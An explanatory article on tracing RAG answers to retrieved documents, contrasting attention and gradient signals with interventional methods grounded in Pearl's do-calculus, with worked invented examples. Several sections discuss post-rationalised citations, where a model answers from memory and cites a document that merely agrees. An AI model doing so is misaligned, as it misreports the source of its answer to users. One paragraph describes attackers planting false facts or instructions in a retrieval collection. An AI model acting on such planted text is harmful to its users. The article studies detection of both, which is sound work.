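# Correlational and Interventional Attribution of Model Answers to Retrieved Documents, and the Role of Do-Calculus

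## What is being asked when an answer is traced to a retrieved document?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to a question and puts them in a large language model's prompt, and the model then writes an answer. Many of these systems also cite the passages, usually with bracketed numbers. Attribution is the task of working out which passage, if any, an answer came from. Some attribution methods look for signals that accompany the answer in the model's ordinary run, such as how much weight it gave each passage. Others change a passage, or a number inside the model, and measure the effect on the answer, which can show what produces it. Causal inference, especially the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, provides the theory for distinguishing these two kinds of evidence.

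### From question to prompt

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced RAG as a combination of two kinds of memory. Parametric memory is whatever the model can answer from its trained weights alone. The other memory was an index of Wikipedia, which a separate neural network, the retriever, searched for each question. Later systems are often simpler. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) uses an off-the-shelf search over Wikipedia and a prompt that joins the search result to the question.

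*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a concrete retrieval pipeline. It splits Wikipedia pages into chunks of 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and puts the page title at the start of each chunk. For each question, BM25, a formula that scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question, selects 30 chunks. A neural network reorders them, and the top five go into the prompt with the question. Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters from the company Cohere, then writes the answer. Nothing in this pipeline makes the answer depend on the five chunks, since the same model weights would have produced an answer without them.

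A much smaller case shows the difficulty better. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a single document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and asked it what the capital of Uganda is. The prompt instructs the model to use and cite the document if it is relevant, to answer from its own knowledge without a citation if it is not, and never to cite information that came from elsewhere. The prompt also supplies the start of the answer, "The capital of Uganda is", so the model has only to add the city and possibly a citation.

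The model may already have known the answer without the document. One can check this by deleting the document and asking again. If the question is about a national capital, the model probably did know. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that parametric memory suffices for popular entities and fails for rare ones.

### From prompt to answer

The model in this example is a transformer, the design also used in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the design by following one token through the model, which is probably the easiest introduction.

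The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector for "Uganda" initially carries general information about the word and its position, but nothing about the words around it. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream.

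Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At position i, a head gives every position j up to and including i a weight a(i, j), with the weights summing to one, and adds this to the stream:

head output at i = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W, summed over all j ≤ i

Here x(j) is the stream at position j and W is a matrix the head learned in training. The attention weights determine which positions the head reads from, and W determines what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate operations. Only attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, so any effect of the document on the word after "The capital of Uganda is" must pass through them.

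The second kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential interpretation of this step as a memory lookup, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies the information associated with them. On that interpretation, the MLP layers are a natural place to store a remembered fact such as Uganda's capital.

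All the intermediate numbers (a head's output, an MLP's output, the state of a stream after some layer) are activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training.

After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

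p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summed over all tokens v

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. A difference between two does, because z(Kampala) − z(Nairobi) equals the natural logarithm of p(Kampala)/p(Nairobi). If Kampala leads by 3, the model gives it about twenty times the probability of Nairobi. (This treats each city as one token, which is a simplification.)

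Most answers have more than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the answer so far. This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If each of a hundred tokens has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Researchers therefore add the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which gives a log-probability of about −10.5 for the same answer. When the log-probability falls by 0.69, the answer becomes half as likely.

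*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the same arithmetic to a single statement within a longer answer, using the probability of the statement's tokens given everything before them. It also uses "logit" in its older statistical sense, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 to the full range of real numbers.

### Support, use and citation

The document in the Kampala prompt may support the claim, the model may have used it, and the model may have cited it, but none of these guarantees the others.

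*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) defines corroborative attribution as identifying the sources that support a statement, whether or not the model used them. A source can be any unit of text that one might credit, from a sentence to a whole document. The test for support may be an exact match, a valid paraphrase, or entailment, meaning that the statement follows logically from the source. People or a trained classifier can judge entailment. The test compares only the statement and the source, so the same sources would corroborate the statement if another model had written it.

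Use is a relation between a source and a particular model. Worledge and colleagues use the term contributive attribution for identifying the sources that caused the model to produce a statement, and they define it by comparison with a world in which the source is missing. Their main definition concerns training data, so they compare the model with one trained without the source. Their appendix covers text in the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues work out that case in full, with methods that give each source an attribution score, a number for how much it mattered to the answer.

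Worledge and colleagues leave open what it means for a document to matter, allowing either a change in how well the model predicts the original output or a change in what the output asserts. Suppose that deleting the document lowered the probability of "Kampala" from 0.99 to 0.90 (invented figures). The document contributed by the first standard but not by the second, because the model's most likely answer is still Kampala.

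A citation, by contrast, is more text that the model generates. In the Kampala prompt, whether the model cites a document depends on whether it generates an opening bracket or a full stop after the city's name. In the pipeline that Wallat and colleagues built, Command R+ writes its answer first without citations and then again with them.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful if the document was also among those retrieved and had a causal impact on the statement. A citation can therefore be correct but unfaithful, usually through what they call post-rationalisation, in which the model answers from parametric memory and then attaches a document that agrees. Shallow word-matching can also lead it to attach a document that merely mentions the answer. In their example, the city is Berlin rather than Kampala, and a second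 document is about its night-life.

| What happened | Support | Use | Citation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model took "Kampala" from the document and cited it | yes | yes | yes | correct and faithful |
| The model remembered "Kampala" and cited the document anyway | yes | no | yes | correct but unfaithful |
| The model took "Kampala" from the document and cited nothing | yes | yes | no | missing citation |
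| The model misread a passage on Entebbe, answered "Entebbe" and cited the passage | no | yes | yes | incorrect, though the passage caused the answer |
| The model remembered "Kampala" and cited a passage on its night-life | no | no | yes | incorrect and unfaithful |

The first two rows are hard to tell apart because in both the reader sees "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" with the same citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that nobody can observe faithfulness from inputs and outputs alone, at least not from a single run. A better check of support will not help either, because the document supports the claim in both rows. Abbas and colleagues point out that the citation should be expected to agree with the answer, since a model that picks its citation after settling on the answer will pick one that matches. The problem also occurs outside toy prompts. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable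 Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions.

The table also simplifies what happens inside the model. Attention heads that copy "Kampala" from the document and MLP layers that supply it from memory add to the same residual stream, and both can raise the same logit in the same run. Whether the model read or remembered the answer may then be a matter of how much each route contributed. Evidence that the model knew a fact does not establish whether it used that knowledge in a particular run, and Abbas and colleagues concede that their best detector measures the knowledge rather than its use.

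### Who needs to know

Readers who are checking a claim have the least reason to care whether the model used the source. Worledge and colleagues list question answering among the tasks that need only corroborative attribution, where the reader opens the source and checks that it supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues are stricter, holding that a passage that agrees with a claim has no confirmatory power unless it produced the claim. This seems too strong for the claim that Kampala is Uganda's capital. A sentence in a reliable encyclopaedia is good evidence for that claim whether or not the model used it.

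The objection is stronger when the retrieved passages disagree and the model cites the one that fits what it learned in training, because the model has then selected the agreement that the reader sees. It also has force when the reader cannot judge the passage. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a medical system that recalls an answer about drug interactions from training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. A reader without the expertise to assess that document will tend to mistake the citation for a record of where the answer came from.

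The case for contributive attribution is clearer for engineers. Suppose the system answers "Entebbe" because one retrieved passage mentions that the colonial government sat there. A search for support may well find nothing, since no passage calls Entebbe the capital today. Contributive attribution would lead to the passage that the model misread, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue for errors of this kind. It would also help the engineer decide whether to work on the retriever or the collection, which is needed if the wrong answer came from a bad passage but not if it came from the model's memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used attribution scores to cut the context down to the sources most relevant to the question and generate the answer again, which improved question answering on several benchmarks.

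An attacker who can add text to the collection may plant a page asserting that the capital of Uganda is Jinja. If the model repeats this and cites the page, a support check passes because the page does support the claim. If the attacker plants an instruction instead of a false fact, the page may not support any claim in the answer, so the same check would not link the two. In both cases the planted text caused the answer, so a method that measures causes might expose it.

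### Two families of methods

Correlational methods analyze unaltered runs of the model. One baseline that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested adds up the attention weights on each source's tokens, averaged over all heads and layers. Another uses the gradient, which measures how steeply the log-probability of the answer would respond to tiny changes in the vectors for those tokens. Comparing the wording of the answer with that of each source is also correlational. Interventional methods change something and run the model again. They delete a source, replace a fact in it with a false one, or copy an activation from one run into another (activation patching). Pearl's do-operator denotes setting a variable in this way rather than observing it. On the Kampala prompt, a correlational method might add up the attention from the final position to the document's six words. An interventional method might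 change "Kampala" to "Jinja" in the document and check which city the model names.

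## What quantity does the do-operator define?

Suppose changing "Kampala" to "Jinja" alters the answer. Pearl's framework provides the two things needed to call that difference an effect of the document: a description of which parts of the system depend on which others, and a rule for what happens to the other parts when one changes.

### A causal model of a retrieval system

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) builds a structural causal model from four ingredients: background variables, whose causes lie outside the model; a probability distribution over them; the variables of interest; and, for each variable of interest, a function that computes it from its direct causes and the background variables. A RAG system fits this description unusually well because most of it is a set of functions that a computer evaluates in order.

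Let W be the text that people have written about the world, C the collection that the retriever searches, M the model's trained weights, Q the question, D the documents in the prompt and Y the answer. Then:

C = f1(W, U1)

M = f2(W, U2)

D = f3(Q, C, U3)

Y = f4(Q, D, M, U4)

The U terms are background factors. U1 includes the operator's decisions about which pages to index, and U4 is the stream of random numbers the model uses to pick tokens. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to what it affects. The documents affect the answer, the question affects both the documents and the answer, and the text of the world affects the answer through the collection and through the model's memory. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) use a smaller graph of the same shape in *When to Trust* for systems that retrieve from databases of facts, with arrows from query to prompt, query to answer and prompt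 to answer.

There is good evidence for both arrows from the question. For retrieval, *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) found that the neural retriever DPR did well on the most common entities but quickly got worse on rarer ones. BM25, the word-matching formula, was less sensitive to rarity. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) also reports that retrievers have a systematic problem with rare entities. For memory, the advantage of popular entities can be large. In one comparison in *RPDR* (2026), accuracy without any document rose from 22.7% for rare entities to 36.4% for infrequent ones and 50.3% for frequent ones.

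The strength of the second arrow varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured how many facts models could recall about entities at three levels of popularity. Recall rose from 0.35 to 0.47 for DeepSeek V3.2 but stayed near 0.09 for Llama 4 Scout.

W also matters, though less obviously, because a subject people write about a lot is both easy to retrieve and easy for the model to recall. An encyclopaedia article on Kampala, for example, may be in both the collection and the training data. In the logs of one deployed system, the collection and the weights are fixed and only the question varies, so W acts through whether the question concerns a well-documented subject. In logs pooled from several systems, or from one system before and after an update, C and M vary too, and W becomes a separate confounder.

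### Seeing and doing

The operation do(X = x) replaces the function that normally computes X with the constant x and leaves all the other functions unchanged. Pearl defines P(Y | do(X = x)) as the distribution of Y in this altered model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the same operation on the graph as erasing every arrow that points into X.

In the RAG system, do(D = d) replaces the third equation with D = d. The retriever no longer determines D, so the prompt contains d whatever the question is. The question and memory still affect the answer directly. An engineer can carry out this intervention by switching off the search and pasting d into the prompt.

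Without the "do", P(Y | D = d) is the distribution of answers in the original system across the runs where the retriever happened to return d. The questions in these runs may differ from those in the other runs, for example by being easier, so comparing the two groups can mix the effect of the document with the effect of the questions.

An invented example illustrates how large the difference can be. A log holds 2,000 questions, half about popular subjects and half about obscure ones. The retriever finds the right document for 90% of the popular questions and 20% of the obscure ones.

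| Subject | Right document in the prompt? | Questions | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | yes | 900 | 810 | 0.90 |
| Popular | no | 100 | 85 | 0.85 |
| Obscure | yes | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Obscure | no | 800 | 240 | 0.30 |

If popularity is ignored, the model answered 910 of the 1,100 questions with the right document correctly, an accuracy of 0.83. It answered 325 of the 900 questions without that document correctly, an accuracy of 0.36. The document seems to add 0.47 to accuracy.

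If we intervene by supplying the right document for all 2,000 questions, the model answers 900 of the popular ones and 500 of the obscure ones correctly, an accuracy of 0.70. If we withhold the document for all of them, it answers 850 and 300 correctly, an accuracy of 0.575. The effect of the document is the difference, 0.125, which is about a quarter of the observed gap.

The observed gap is larger than the effect in either group, which is 0.05 for popular questions and 0.20 for obscure ones. Most of the gap arises because 82% of the questions with the right document were popular, against 11% of those without. Ren and colleagues make the same point about their graph, where the query confounds prompt and answer. The figure of 0.125 could be calculated from the table only because popularity is the sole confounder in this example and the log records it. Reweighting in this way is Pearl's back-door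 adjustment.

A retrieved document can have a negative effect on the answer. In an example from *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 correctly answered from memory that George H. W. Bush studied at Yale. Given a retrieved passage that placed his presidential library on the campus of Texas A&M University, it answered Texas A&M instead.

### The effect on one answer

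The log example concerns an average over many questions, but someone asking which document produced a particular answer has one question, one set of documents and one answer. Whether a change would have altered the outcome in that one case is a counterfactual question. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places counterfactual questions on the top rung of Pearl's three-rung ladder, above association and intervention.

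In medicine, the top rung is mostly out of reach because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. With a language model, both observations are possible. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about simulated survey respondents, each of whom can receive every version of the prompt. Similarly, a model can answer the same question with and without a document, so the question cannot confound the comparison.

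Let R be the answer the model gave to question q, d the documents it had, and d′ the same documents with source i set to some alternative. The target quantity is then:

effect of source i = log P(R | q, do(D = d)) − log P(R | q, do(D = d′))

A positive value means the source made the answer more probable. In the earlier invented case, where deleting the Kampala document lowers the probability of "Kampala" from 0.99 to 0.90, the effect is 0.095.

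Joshi and colleagues define an estimand as a quantity that would answer the question of interest if computed exactly, and they want researchers to state it before choosing a method. The formula above does not quite meet this definition yet, because it does not specify the alternative or what else stays the same. Log-probability is also only one possible outcome, and researchers must still decide whether to report single answers or an average over questions.

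These details need to be settled first because they can change the result. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, studied the related problem of tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples. They used an image classifier simple enough to calculate many of the effects exactly, then varied the behaviour they measured, the change they made to an example and how the model responded to the change. Several of these variations changed the ranking of the examples, and in one comparison the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Two attribution methods can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

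### Choosing the alternative

Deletion is the simplest alternative. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove a source's tokens from the prompt, and note that they could have replaced them with a placeholder. Deletion shortens the prompt and shifts later text to earlier positions. A blank of the same length avoids this but gives the model unusual input. Van Dort and Heuss instead substitute an irrelevant document. They sample factual sentences with the same structure, the same type of relation, and the same number of tokens in the subject and object, so that the two prompts line up token by token.

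A contradicting document is a different sort of alternative, because it supports another answer. Suppose deletion lowers the probability of "Kampala" to 0.90, but a document naming Jinja lowers it to 0.05. The effect is 0.095 by deletion and about 3 by contradiction. The deletion effect measures what the document added to what the model could do without it, while the contradiction effect measures how far the model follows a document that conflicts with its memory. A reader who asks whether the model "used" the document could reasonably mean either.

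Abbas and colleagues prefer contradiction to deletion. They replace a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and count an answer as coming from memory if the model repeats the original value. They argue that deletion withdraws support from every candidate answer at once, whereas a false value forces the model to choose between two. If other passages or memory can still supply the answer, deletion has little effect, regardless of where the original answer came from.

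Their own results show that "contradicting" is still too vague. With false dates 2 to 5 years from the true one, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of the cases that could be decided, compared with 8.2% for shifts of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. Presumably the model assigns a lower probability to a date that is two centuries off. One assumption of causal inference that Ren and colleagues list is that a treatment has a single well-defined version. "Replace the date with a false one" fails that condition, so a rate reported without the size of the shift is hard to interpret.

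The wording of the context also affects the answer. In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) asked the retrieval model ATLAS for the capital of Sweden. When the context stated that Milan became the official capital of Sweden in 1634, ATLAS answered Milan with probability 0.95. When the context was "Milan has been the capital since 1634", it answered Stockholm with probability 0.51. Both contexts contradict the true answer, but the second never mentions Sweden.

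### Choosing the outcome

The most obvious outcome to measure is the answer itself. We can change the document, generate again and check whether the text differs. But if the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, this randomness (U4) can produce different answers from an identical prompt, so a change after an edit may be due to chance.

One could generate many answers under each condition and compare their frequencies, but this is slow. With 100 answers per condition, the standard error on the difference between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 is about 0.03, a third of the difference itself. The method is impractical for long answers, because a hundred-token answer with a probability of 0.00003 would turn up only about once in 33,000 attempts.

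Scoring a fixed answer avoids the problem. Given the prompt together with R, the model yields the probability of R in one pass, so nobody needs to estimate it from samples. U4 plays no part because the model picks no tokens. Two passes, one with d and one with d′, give the effect with no sampling noise. (Always taking the most probable token also removes the randomness, but then the outcome registers nothing until the leading token changes.)

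Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, chose log-probability for this reason. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. They divide the input and output into units, such as sentences or steps, and write a structural equation for each output unit:

log P(unit t | everything before it) = γ(t) + Σ β(j, t) · present(j) + noise, summed over all earlier units j

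Here present(j) is 1 if unit j is in the text and 0 if it has been removed, and β(j, t) is the effect of unit j on unit t. The method estimates these effects by removing one unit at a time and scoring the remaining text as it stands. The number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of units, whereas earlier methods regenerated the reasoning after each change. The same equation would work for a RAG answer, with the sentences of the documents as the earlier units.

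A fixed answer has a cost, which is that its probability belongs to one wording. If an edit leads the model to write "Uganda's capital is Kampala" instead of "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the score of the original sentence falls although the claim is the same. Nor does the score show where the lost probability went. Farahani and Johansson deal with this second problem by naming a rival answer. Their outcome is

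Y = log [P(counterfactual answer | context) / P(true answer | context)]

which equals a logit difference if each answer is one token. They write the total effect as TE = Y(X ← 1) − Y(X ← 0), where the arrow stands for the do-operator. X is 0 for the original context and 1 for a context in which another entity of the same type, such as Milan, replaces the true answer. A large total effect means that the model copies from the context. ATLAS mostly did so, even though the experiment used only questions it could also answer from memory. (To find which parts of the model carry this effect, they use the natural indirect effect, the quantity behind activation patching.)

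A second series of experiments used the same formula but changed the meaning of X. The context now always contained the false answer, and X recorded whether the words for the subject or the relation were intact or blurred by noise. The total effect (TE) then measured how much those words contribute to the model's decision to rely on the context. What TE measures therefore depends heavily on how X is defined.

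The choice of scale can also change which document has the larger effect. Suppose one document raises the probability of its answer from 0.90 to 0.99, and another, for a different question, raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. The second has the larger effect in log-probability (0.51 against 0.095), but the first has the larger effect in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) (2.4 against 0.85). The two scales cannot disagree in this way when documents are changed one at a time for a single answer, because every comparison starts from the same probability and both scales preserve order.

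### Choosing what stays the same

An intervention affects only what is downstream of it. If two retrieved passages both state that Kampala is the capital, removing the first with do() leaves the second in place, and the answer stays the same. This is common. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested 157 facts in long documents. For 41% to 56% of them, masking the region annotators had marked as the source left the answer unchanged, although masking every copy of the fact changed it. A near-zero effect here correctly measures the effect of one copy when the others are present, but it does not show that the model didn't use the document.

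Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, handle this by measuring each effect twice. They also study chains of thought, and they alter a step by slightly changing the numbers in it. With X = 1 for the original step, X = 0 for the altered one, and y* for the model's original final answer, they define:

ATE(c) = P(y* | C = c, do(X = 1)) − P(y* | C = c, do(X = 0))

C is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they have been altered. The step's effect when C = 1 shows whether the step is necessary given the earlier steps, and its effect when C = 0 shows whether it can lead the model to the answer more or less alone. The score is the average of the absolute values of the two effects.

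If two passages state the same fact, the answer might have probability 0.95 with either or both and 0.30 with neither. Altering one passage then has no effect if the other is intact, but lowers the probability by 0.65 if the other is gone. The score is 0.325, so the passage no longer looks irrelevant. But a passage that raised the probability by 0.325 in both conditions would get the same score, as would one that lowered it by 0.325. It seems better to report the two effects separately, with their signs. The single equation that Wei and colleagues fit has a related weakness because it adds up the effects of separate units, so it cannot represent two copies that matter only when both are missing.

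We must also decide whether to hold fixed the part of the answer already written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues, do so by scoring each statement given the text before it. If the first sentence of an answer took "Kampala" from the document and the third repeats it, deleting the document will barely lower the probability of the third, because the first still supplies the name. The measurement therefore omits the document's effect through the first sentence. To include that effect, the model has to rewrite the answer from the beginning, which brings back the sampling noise.

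Experimenters sometimes hold something fixed by accident. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the body of each passage but not its title, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have a body about 2029. If a model read 2016 in the title, they counted it as answering from memory. When they also edited the titles and discarded questions that contained the value, the rates of answering from memory roughly halved.

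An edit can also change more than the experimenter intended. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes this problem in simulations of people, where altering the treatment in a prompt can shift what the model infers about attributes the prompt does not mention, so that the two conditions in effect compare different people. Similarly, a false date may change how much the model trusts the whole passage. Abbas and colleagues found that in about a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5-14B, the model reported the false value but also gave the true one and said that the source seemed wrong. The edit causes this loss of trust, so it rightly belongs to the effect that the do-operator defines. But it is probably not part of what someone means by the influence of the original passage, which gave no cause for distrust.

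The model's weights also stay the same, so deleting a document from the prompt does not delete its content from the model's memory. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, separate the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it carries. The two are the same if only the passage carries the knowledge, but they differ if the model also learned it in training, since removing the text may then change nothing. They compared models before and after further training that added such knowledge. For Llama 3 8B, the rankings that four attribution methods gave to the same passages before and after this training agreed only weakly, at 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. They regard this as a failure of the methods. It would be fairer to say that the methods measure a different quantity from the one the paper wants,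 because do(D = d′) concerns the text in the prompt, and the effect of that text does shrink when the model can answer from memory.

### One answer or an average

A user who doubts a citation needs to know the effect on that one answer. An engineer deciding whether to pay for a better retriever needs an average effect, and must specify which questions to average over. In the invented log, the average effect was 0.125 over all questions. It was only 0.077 over the 1,100 questions for which the retriever found the right document, because most of those were popular and the model could usually answer them without the document. Over the 900 questions for which the retriever failed, it was 0.183, which is the relevant average for deciding whether to buy a better retriever.

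Experiments also select their questions, often for good reasons. Farahani and Johansson kept only those that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without the context, to ensure that memory and the document competed as sources of the answer. Their average therefore describes questions ATLAS could already answer from memory, and gives no estimate for the obscure questions that retrieval is mainly meant to help with.

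## Why can attention weights and gradients point to the wrong document?

Attention weights and gradients can both rank documents in the wrong order, but they are easier to obtain than a direct measurement of each document's effect. Measuring an effect by changing the document takes at least one extra run of the model per document. Attention weights need almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them when it produces an answer. Gradients need one backward pass through the network, the calculation also used in training, which gives a value for every token of every document at once.

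"Correlational" is a slightly loose word for these signals, because attention weights are part of the computation and different weights would generally produce a different output. But reading the weights off an ordinary run is only observation, and we can't infer from a weight of 0.6 on a document what the answer would have been without it. The question is also a common cause of the weights and the answer. A question about Uganda's capital draws attention to a document about Uganda's capital and also prompts the model to recall "Kampala" from memory, so high attention and the right answer occur together whether or not the document made any difference.

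A gradient is closer to an intervention, but it measures the effect of only a tiny change to the input. Attribution concerns the effect of deleting or replacing a document, which is a large change. The gradient at the original input predicts that effect only if the output responds at about the same rate throughout the change.

### What one attention head adds to the answer

An attention head adds up the value vectors of the positions it reads from (the x(j) · W of the earlier formula), each multiplied by its attention weight. An attention score uses only the weights, but the head's effect on the answer also depends on the value vectors. We can define a text's "push" as the amount the head would add to the answer's logit if it gave that text all its weight. Here is an invented case with two documents.

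| Text | Attention weight | Push | Weight × push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Document B | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Everything else | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The head adds 0.36 to the logit. Going by attention, A matters six times as much as B.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) gives the standard formula for attention weights. The head computes a match score between a position and every position it can attend to, then applies softmax to turn the scores into weights that sum to one. Deleting one text therefore raises the weights on the others in proportion. Without B, the document with the least attention, A's weight rises to 0.67 and the head adds only 0.07, which is four-fifths less support for the answer than before. Without A, the document with the most attention, B's weight rises to 0.25 and the head adds 0.75, double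 its original support.

In general, if the head adds s in total, deleting a text with weight a lowers this by

a · (push − s) / (1 − a)

A text supports the answer only if its push is above the head's current total, which is 0.36 here. A's push is 0.1, so A mainly takes attention away from B. Multiplying weight by push, as in the last column of the table, correctly ranks B first but still gets the sign of A's effect wrong.

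*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a similar product to find the heads that retrieve an answer from a long text. It ranks heads by how much the information they bring from the relevant passage raises the answer's logit, then replaces the output of the top-ranked heads with its average. On most models, this damaged the answers more than removing the heads ranked highest by attention alone. Removing heads that raised the logit using other parts of the text did about as little harm as removing random heads, which suggests that the damage did not come simply from removing heads that raise the answer's logit. These results are about choosing heads rather than documents, but they suggest that attention weights alone leave out something important.

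Models also give a lot of attention to tokens with little relevant content. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how much attention weight small language models give to tokens at different distances back. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a token 95 positions back received about an eighth of the weight of a token 5 positions back. A token exactly 100 positions back received 3.7 times the weight of the token at 5, because the token sampled at that distance was the first in the text. Models tend to put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens, whatever these are, a pattern known as an attention sink.

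A document that contains a sink token will get a high attention score whether or not it influenced the answer. Sinks also change the effects of the other documents. Suppose a sink takes most of the weight in the example, so that A gets 0.06, B gets 0.01 and everything else, including the sink, gets 0.93. The head now adds 0.036, and deleting A lowers this to 0.032 instead of raising it, even though A still has six times B's weight and the pushes are the same. The two documents' weights are therefore not enough to predict even the direction of an effect.

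### Many layers and many heads

The example had one head in one layer. With several layers, information can reach the answer through positions outside the source document. In the Kampala prompt, an early head might copy "Kampala" from the document into the stream at the word "Uganda" in the question, and a later head might copy it from there to the end of the prompt. The final position may then give the document no attention, although the document supplied the answer. Attention can also credit the wrong document. If document A comes before document B, early heads can copy information from A into the streams at B's words, and later attention to those words will raise B's score even though the information came from A.

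Attention rollout is meant to address this by averaging the heads within each layer and multiplying the layers' weights together. If the weight from "Uganda" to the document is 0.8 and the weight from the final position to "Uganda" is 0.9, the document gets 0.72 through that route. (The full version also mixes in each position's own stream, which passes from layer to layer without attention.) Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared attribution methods in 2024 and found rollout less effective than just averaging the weights. One possible reason is that a product of attention weights still leaves out the push.

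Documents can also influence an answer through its earlier sentences. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that the usual procedure misses this influence because it scores the prompt separately for each generated token and adds up the results. Suppose the third sentence of an answer draws 0.05 of its influence from document A, 0.15 from document B and 0.80 from the first sentence, which itself drew 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B (invented figures). The usual procedure scores B three times as high as A. If we divide the first sentence's 0.80 between A and B in proportion to their influence on it, A gets 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.77 and B gets 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.23.

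Walker and Ewetz do this for all tokens at once. They set negative scores to zero, scale each token's incoming scores to sum to one, and add up the influence along every path from the prompt. Across models and multi-step reasoning datasets, this improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40% on average. However, a document with evidence against the answer can no longer have a negative score. Whether 0.77 or 0.05 is the better figure for A depends on whether the target quantity holds the earlier sentences fixed.

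Heads within a layer also do different things. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave Phi-3.5-mini a football report in which a kicker scores from 27, 21 and 25 yards, and asked for his shortest field goal. The model's reply listed all three distances. One head in layer 19 attended to exactly those three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to words that seem unrelated to the question. An average over all heads gives these three heads equal weight, and in this example the highest average score went to a seemingly arbitrary token.

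### Gradients and saturation

Gradients avoid some of these problems because a backward pass accounts for the value vectors, the renormalised weights and every route through the layers. In the one-head example, the derivative of the head's total with respect to a text's match score is a · (push − s), which is −0.16 for A and 0.26 for B. The signs are right, but B's derivative is larger in size even though deleting A changes the total more (0.39 against 0.29). The derivative omits a factor of 1/(1 − a), which is largest for texts with a lot of attention.

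This error can get much worse when documents overlap. Let a and b be 1 if two documents that support the same answer are present and 0 if they are absent, and let the probability of the answer be

p = sigmoid(6(a + b) − 3), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

With both documents, p is 0.9999. The gradient with respect to a is 6p(1 − p), or about 0.0007. Removing one document lowers p to 0.953, a loss of about 0.05, which is more than sixty times what the gradient predicts. Removing both lowers it to 0.047, a loss of 0.95. The gradient is tiny because the curve is almost flat at its upper end, which is called saturation. A document that had no effect would also have a gradient near zero.

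The size of the problem depends on which outcome is measured. On the log-odds scale, the same model is linear with a gradient of 6, and removing either document lowers the log-odds by exactly 6. Switching to log-odds works here because the sigmoid is the only nonlinear step, but it won't always work in a transformer, which has many others, including the softmax in every attention head. Log-probability, which many gradient methods use, doesn't help even in this example, since its gradient is also about 0.0007.

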